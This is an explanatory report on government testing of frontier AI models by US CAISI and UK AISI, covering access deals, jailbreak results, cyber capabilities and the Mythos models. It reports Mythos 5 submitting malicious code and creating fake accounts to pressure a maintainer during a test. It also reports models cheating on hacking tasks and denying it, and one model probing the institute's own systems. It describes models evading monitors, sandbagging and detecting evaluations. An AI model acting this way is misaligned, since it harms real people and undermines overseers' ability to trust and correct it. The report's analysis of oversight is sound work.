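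The September ruling covers the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them, so it doesn't by itself prevent NNSA from testing Claude. Anthropic can also keep running the classifier without the government's help. But the classifier's indicators came from tests of models that are now far out of date, and as of February 2026 Anthropic had no nuclear tests of its own. If NNSA did stop testing, it's possible that nobody with the necessary clearance has tested Anthropic's newer models for nuclear weapons knowledge, unless the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of US agencies that tests AI for national security risks, has taken over.

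## Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, which chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, is the US government's main tester of AI models. It is a small civilian office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It can't make a company submit a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements. By May 2026, five leading developers had signed, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. A month later, Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing the results.

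### From two agreements to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The agreements set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Both agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could hold back a model without breaking the law.

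The agreements survived the change of president in 2025, unlike Biden's reporting requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI that June and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's stated aim in 2024 was mainly safety research, but by 2026 its aims also included helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

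In February, amid Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using the company's technology. But in May a spokesperson described the company's partnership with CAISI as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The order apparently didn't end all official testing of Claude, though the statement doesn't show whether anyone still tests it for nuclear weapons knowledge.

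### What each side gives

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses every dangerous request would score zero on a test of weapons knowledge, even if it could answer every question without its safeguards. Testers who have both versions can separately measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards restrict it.

CAISI gives the companies its findings and help from government experts. Officials can see upcoming models before the public does. Some of the 40 evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026.

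Neither announcement mentions a minimum testing period, limits on which officials may see the results, or a duty on the company to wait for the findings or act on them. CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to release it, unless another part of the government intervenes.

### Bringing in the rest of the government

CAISI's own staff can't judge every danger. The agencies that know most about weapons and hacking, meanwhile, don't all have their own agreements with AI companies. The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 to bring the two together. Its name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, and its founding members were:

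- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the National Institutes of Health
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security

Members of the US AI Safety Institute's government taskforce develop tests together, assess risks and try to get models to provide dangerous help. Their work covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

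The current agreements also allow classified testing like NNSA's work with Claude, in which officials can ask secret questions but the company may see only the officials' conclusions. NIST hasn't said how often CAISI does classified testing.

In an unclassified example of this cooperation, specialists from NSA and CISA read records of OpenAI's o1 model attempting hacking challenges during a 2024 test. They gave their opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. A percentage score can't provide that kind of judgment, and few people outside those agencies are as well placed to give it.

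### The joint tests of late 2024

The o1 test was one of two joint tests that the US and British institutes described publicly. The other covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024. Both models are now far out of date, but the reports show how this kind of testing works.

The institutes examined both models for skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several already available.

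Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning that it could take actions as well as answer questions. The model proposed a step, such as running a command, and the testers' software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of turns. Staff first practised on a separate set of tasks to fix faults in their own set-up that might make the model look less capable than it was.

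| Model and test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude: "apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Claude: improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude: software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| Claude: general reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |
| o1: 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1: "technical non-expert" hacking tasks (UK) | 79% | 90% |
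| o1: "apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 46% | 46% |

The score for improving other AI models runs from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most that humans had achieved). The other scores are success rates. The Claude figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and the o1 figures come from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. In the US hacking test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few challenges, each score has a standard error of about seven or eight percentage points. Claude's deficit is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference in ability, and o1's lead of four challenges is weak evidence at best.

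The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The 45% for o1 is the share of challenges it solved at least once in ten tries. Its average success rate on a single try was 35%. The higher figure is probably more relevant to security, because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has failed and try again.

The biology results depended even more on the set-up. US AISI gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without outside tools, it did significantly worse than human experts on every type of question except those about reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A tester who hadn't supplied the software would have told officials that the model was well below expert level. UK AISI didn't publish its biology findings on Claude.

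The results on safeguards were the clearest. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI used only publicly available ones, and most of them worked. UK AISI added some of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. NIST noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses and that companies may have further defences against misuse. Still, officials had good reason to assume that a determined user could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do anything it was capable of.

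### What the tests could not show

In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was safe to release. They had tested a few skills for a limited time and spent much less than it would cost to have a person do the tasks. Users with more time and money would probably get more out of the model. The institutes also tested an early version of o1, which had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, so the public received a somewhat different model from the one tested.

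The institutes measured only what a model could do by itself or with tools, so the tests were also not uplift studies. Rising scores on hacking puzzles are a reason to look for uplift, but they don't measure it.

Comparing each model with its recent predecessors can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each new model's success rate on the challenges is five percentage points higher than the last model's. No single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the rate would have risen by 50 points. To catch this, testers need to set a fixed level of ability that would worry them, regardless of how other models perform.

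The institutes gave the companies their findings before release, but NIST published the results for Claude four weeks after the model came out. NIST didn't mention any change that Anthropic had made in response to the findings. The exercise showed that two governments could get early access to a model and test it independently, but not that their findings affected a release.

### The repairs of 2025

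There is better evidence from 2025 that official testing can change what companies do. CAISI and UK AISI looked for security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's advanced systems, including ways around their safeguards. They reported their findings to the companies, which made fixes and then published accounts of the improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

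This resembles how security researchers usually handle flaws in ordinary software. They tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and describe the flaw publicly only afterwards, if at all. The company gets a better product and officials learn how strong its defences are, while attackers get no instructions.

NIST's short statement doesn't specify how many weaknesses there were, how serious they were, or whether the testers tried again after the repairs. Even after the known weaknesses are fixed, a safeguard may have others that testers haven't found.

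Voluntary cooperation was also fairly easy in this case, because the companies could fix these problems without giving up a product. Cooperating would be much harder if testing showed that a model was too dangerous to release at all, and CAISI has published no such finding.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story. The pause was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed the week before to set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release.

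The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House gave no public reason for it. Its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

There may also have been a struggle over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Hsiao wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) that the move had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision was about security and how much was about control.

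The evidence that the reports stopped is much stronger than the evidence for why they stopped. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Even before the halt, the public saw only part of CAISI's work. NIST announced in May that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, but CAISI may not have published all of them. The public reports include ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and a later one on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

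CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, and it has continued to help develop public methods. In October, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with CAISI about chemistry knowledge that could help either a legitimate chemist or an attacker. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right, while the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

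In November, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). So outsiders can still learn something about how officials think models should be tested, but not what CAISI finds when it tests a particular model.

### A small office with a new name

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

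The center has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). It still had no permanent director in November.

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. No current staff count seems to be public. NIST's figure of 40 evaluations averages about two a month since the first agreements. At that rate, $10 million a year would allow at most about $420,000 per evaluation, with nothing left for standards, research or administration. The institutes wrote in 2024 that more time and resources would allow firmer conclusions, and the models have become far more capable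 since.

Some members of Congress want to expand the center. In June, the House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on hiring technical experts, but withdrew them because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

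The center's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

### Should the government publish what it finds?

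Secrecy is easy to defend for methods of getting dangerous help from models, since attackers could use them too. Test questions also need protection. Max Fenkell, who leads policy at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they can do well on familiar questions without having the broader skill.

But the testers already withheld this sort of information before June 2026. UK AISI withheld its biology results on Claude, and NIST's 2025 statement described none of the weaknesses that the testers had found. The halt also covers general conclusions, such as whether a new model is much better at hacking than the previous one.

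Publishing general conclusions can also do some harm. If CAISI announced that one widely available model was far better than others at breaking into computers, criminals would know which to use. I expect this harm to be small, because companies often announce such abilities themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra.

There is little evidence so far that companies would share less if officials published embarrassing results. NIST reported in 2024 that testers had got past Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic later renewed its agreement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements a month before news of the halt, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI a week before it. But companies may have been comfortable partly because CAISI published so little about American models, so they might still share less if it published everything.

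The main argument for publishing CAISI's evaluations is that outsiders have few other independent results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. CAISI's evaluations are an exception, but they can't help the public, smaller companies or foreign governments if only the US government and the developer see them. Publication also makes political interference riskier, because independent researchers can challenge a conclusion that doesn't fit the evidence.

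Congress could provide a check in private, but only if the Commerce Department answers its questions. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Lofgren is a political opponent of the administration, and her complaint covers much more than CAISI, but private oversight still looks like a weak substitute for public reports.

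The case for withholding details is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding everything. After a model's release, CAISI could identify the model, list the dangers it tested for and give a general result, while keeping the test questions and techniques secret. If it found a weakness the company could fix, it could wait to publish until the fix was in place.

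## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's partner in the joint tests of 2024, still publishes much of what it finds. It is part of Britain's science and technology department and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Most of the models it wants to test come from American companies, which share them voluntarily. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until US officials had tested them.

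### How the institute gets access

UK AISI receives roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's budget. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. By May 2024, six months after its launch, the institute had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Its website describes its computing resources only as "substantial".

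The institute works with four of the largest developers. In September 2025 it described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, that December it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, according to its blog. The blog mentions no similar agreement with xAI, which has signed one with CAISI.

These companies have given the institute much more than early access to their models. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with the model's hacking safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no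 confirmed cases. Institute staff have also run test attacks on the monitoring systems that companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI agents.

In return, the companies get expert testing, including the search for weak safeguards that led to the 2025 repairs. The institute's staff also compare a model's abilities with the company's own risk thresholds, which helps the company decide which precautions its safety framework requires. The institute works on hacking with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

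UK AISI needs a company's help mainly to test a model before release or without its safeguards. It doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download or buy. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### What it tests and whom it tells

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the broadest public account of this work and draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The institute tests whether models can help with dangerous chemistry and biology, break into computers, carry out long tasks alone, and copy themselves onto other machines. It also tests how easily someone can get past the models' safeguards. In some tests, a model answers questions and a computer marks the answers. In others, the model writes laboratory instructions or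 attacks a simulated network. The institute also runs uplift studies.

The developer needs the most detail, because it can't fix a weakness without knowing how the testers exploited it. The institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tests from the public and sometimes also conceals which model it tested. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute called the newest model only DERWENT in a December 2026 report and didn't name the developer.

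Much less is public about what the institute tells ministers. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the Trends Report, presents the report as data for decision makers and says it isn't meant to recommend policies. The institute's directors can approach the prime minister directly, as they did in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which they published in November.

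### Two years of results

The Trends Report found rapid improvement in every area of ability that the institute tested.

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on "apprentice" hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
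| Score on open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher (2025) |
| Time for an expert to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better got about 61% of them right. In a separate study, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

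The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, so the model group's success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would put the model group at 54%, or 2.7 times as high. People would still have to carry out the plan, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models had no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because the most determined participants both asked more questions and worked harder.

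The safeguards result needs even more caution because it comes from just two systems and covers biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. The government's announcement called it a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The testers got past the first system's safeguards with a publicly known trick but had to invent a new one for the second. Basic, widely available tricks worked on some other recent systems, and the institute eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested. The 40-fold figure is therefore better evidence of what a company can achieve when it tries hard than of how safe models in general have become.

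The ability scores may be too low. Two weeks spent improving one model's instructions and software tools raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

The figures are also out of date. In the Trends Report, UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it had found that the length was doubling every few months and that the pace was increasing.

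### Mythos Preview and the simulated attacks

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Some tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others were multi-step simulations, in which a model has to work through a network of computers that resembles a real target, and each step may depend on the one before.

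The institute found "continued improvement" on the single challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulations. Soon afterwards, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, presumably after Mythos Preview, to complete one of its simulations from start to finish. Only a few months earlier, the Trends Report had described a nine-stage simulation. Of the first three stages, models increasingly completed the easiest but rarely the other two.

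The simulations could show a bigger jump than the single challenges partly because small improvements on each step compound over a whole attack. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and a model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. It will complete the whole attack only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it will complete the attack 63% of the time. The simulations are more useful to officials because a real intruder has to complete the whole attack. But a model's success against a real company would also depend on whether the company's staff noticed the intruder and responded.

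### Models that are harder to monitor

The institute's latest major publication, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), came out on December 2. Developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, so they often use a second AI model to monitor them. This model reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to stop the agent before it causes harm.

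In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and they more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions. Monitoring still works fairly well when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

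In May, the institute had warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) that oversight might erode in this way, based partly on 25 expert interviews. It then tracked the problem in models that companies gave it before release, and within seven months it had measurements to support the forecast. Outsiders without early access would have had to wait for each model to be released.

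### When a model suspects a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way in real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell testing from real use and change its behaviour accordingly.

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. They run a test that catches 90% of such models and never fails a well-behaved one. If the model passes, the chance that it would misbehave in real use falls to about 9%. Now suppose that a model that would misbehave could recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in them. It would pass the same test 91% of the time, so a pass would lower the chance only to 48%.

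In 96% of runs of one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported. This doesn't mean the model concluded that it was, or acted on the idea. But Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of conversations that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape an important choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, officials can't correct their results for the effect.

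A model can hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. By December 2025, UK AISI had seen models sandbag when told to but had found no case of a model doing so unprompted. Its methods for detecting sandbagging were less reliable on a harder task.

Disguising the tests is difficult. In April 2026, the institute reported that an AI agent confined to an isolated part of its research platform had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite efforts to prevent this. Government testers are also at a disadvantage because they usually see only how a model behaves in tests, while labs can compare that with its behaviour in millions of real conversations.

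Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

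Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves much less weight.

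Cheating can distort the results too, usually by making a model look more skilled than it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute checked in July had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute had accidentally made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Officials who saw only the scores would miss all of this, so someone has to read the records of what the model did.

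### The White House asks to go first

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access to it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

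On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly also been involved in stopping CAISI's publications. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also noted that the developers are American and said it was standing policy for the US to test every new frontier model first.

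If this was an established policy, it hadn't previously kept the institute from testing Anthropic's models before release. But it fit the administration's wider approach that summer. In June the administration had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and in July Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that it was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

Officials had asked for a delay, which would not necessarily have prevented British testing altogether. But a delay can easily last beyond a model's release, especially when companies release new models every few weeks. On September 22, two days before the news broke, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

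Neither company explained itself publicly. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have agreed so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, citing Politico, reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies had not objected. The article also says that the White House made its request in late September and that Anthropic restricted access afterward. But Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9, so either officials had asked by then or the company first withheld it for its own reasons.

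On September 25, a British official told Bloomberg that Politico's report was accurate. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American companies could again give Britain early access. Neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately commented, and the reason for the reversal isn't public. The institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so at least Anthropic had resumed sharing models.

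### Is voluntary access good enough?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how much companies let UK AISI see and publish. On September 28, in the middle of the dispute, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. On October 23, it published its investigation of Mythos 5 on the same day as Anthropic's own analysis. Neither report was flattering, yet Anthropic still gave the institute Mythos 5.2. A company facing a regulator that could fine it might hand over only what the law required and have its lawyers check every exchange. This argument is plausible, but no one can know how open these companies would have been under a British law.

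Critics reply that a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it likes. The September episode shows that they are right, and that the problem can start outside the company, since a request from another government seems to have been enough. Britain had no rule to enforce and nowhere to appeal, and British officials would have had to rely on whatever the companies or the Americans chose to tell them.

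The exclusion probably mattered less in practice than the headlines suggested. It lasted only about a month after the release of Mythos 5.1, and for much of that time UK AISI couldn't have run its full set of tests anyway, because it had paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. It resumed most testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A similar gap could do much more harm if it coincided with a sudden jump in what models can do.

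A British law could have helped in September if it had banned companies from selling a new model in Britain before the institute had tested it. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have had a strong commercial reason to resist an informal American request. But the law would have done little against a binding US order such as the June export controls, because Britain could have kept the model off its own market but couldn't have made the company send it to the institute. The law might also have led companies to release models later in Britain than elsewhere.

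The government doesn't seem to have introduced a bill of this kind. In a speech at the United Nations on September 22, Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. UK AISI is helping to carry this out. But *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute wants to agree on good practice with the industry first, which could later inform formal technical standards.

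## Claude Mythos Preview and the sharing of software flaws

In early 2026, Anthropic's staff found that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at breaking into software than any of the company's earlier models. Their tests also uncovered thousands of flaws in widely used programs, almost none of which had been fixed. Governments had an interest in both findings, but Anthropic couldn't share them in the same way. The test results described Anthropic's own model, while the flaws were in other people's products, and a spy or criminal could use each one until the product's maker fixed it.

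### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program misbehave, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a software environment cut off from the internet and other systems, and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy checked each report and discarded the trivial ones.

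One run found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the stretches that the other computer hasn't yet confirmed receiving. An attacker could reply with a number so far outside the expected range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD would then treat the number as both before the missing stretch and after the last confirmed byte, which should be impossible. It would delete the only entry on its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. That run cost under $50, but Anthropic needed about a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, to get it.

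The company also compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, previously its best model. In one test, the models tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. In another, they looked for ways to crash or take over about 1,000 open-source projects, starting from roughly 7,000 points in the code.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
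| Crashes at the two mildest levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program | 0 | 10 |

The number of mild crashes only a little more than doubled, so the bigger advance was in turning flaws into attacks. Ten takeovers from 7,000 starting points is a rate of one in 700, but an attacker can try every starting point and may need only one takeover. The Firefox figure is the number of successful attempts, so the same flaw may be counted more than once, and the target was the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the browser's other defences. In a separate case, though, the model combined four flaws to get out of a browser and past the operating system's defences.

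Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This suggests the model helps novices a lot, but Carlini and colleagues don't report how often such requests failed, and nobody tried the same task without the model.

They also estimated that Anthropic had more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of less severe ones. The estimate is based on 198 reports that human experts checked. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. However, Anthropic sends its experts the flaws it considers most severe, so the 198 may not resemble the rest. The check is good evidence that the model wasn't inventing flaws, but weaker evidence of how many critical ones it had found.

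Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons. The company wanted defenders to have time to repair important systems before similar models became widely available. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

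### Who knew before the announcement

The companies that had the model before Anthropic announced it on April 7 are much easier to identify than the officials who knew about it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

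The announcement gives far less detail about governments. Anthropic said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, which suggests the talks began before April 7, but it gave no names, agencies or dates. It also didn't say whether the officials had received test results, access to the model or details of any unpatched flaw.

Less than six weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Agencies didn't need access to the model for their officials to be briefed on it, but they did need access to scan their own software with it. None of the eleven named partners is a government agency, so some agencies may have heard about the danger before they could use the best tool for reducing it.

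The announcement doesn't mention briefing any foreign government. UK AISI tested the model's hacking skills that spring, so Britain soon had its own evidence, but this doesn't show that British officials knew about those skills before April 7. The eleven named partners are all based in the United States. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations, but the announcement didn't name them, so readers couldn't tell whether any foreign bank or power company had the same early access.

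In July, an unnamed senior White House official told reporters on a background call that the government's new programme for handling software flaws would use Mythos and other companies' models to find them, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The call is fairly good evidence of the administration's plans, but it doesn't help establish who knew what in April.

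### Giving defenders a head start

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The company offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Partners agreed to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

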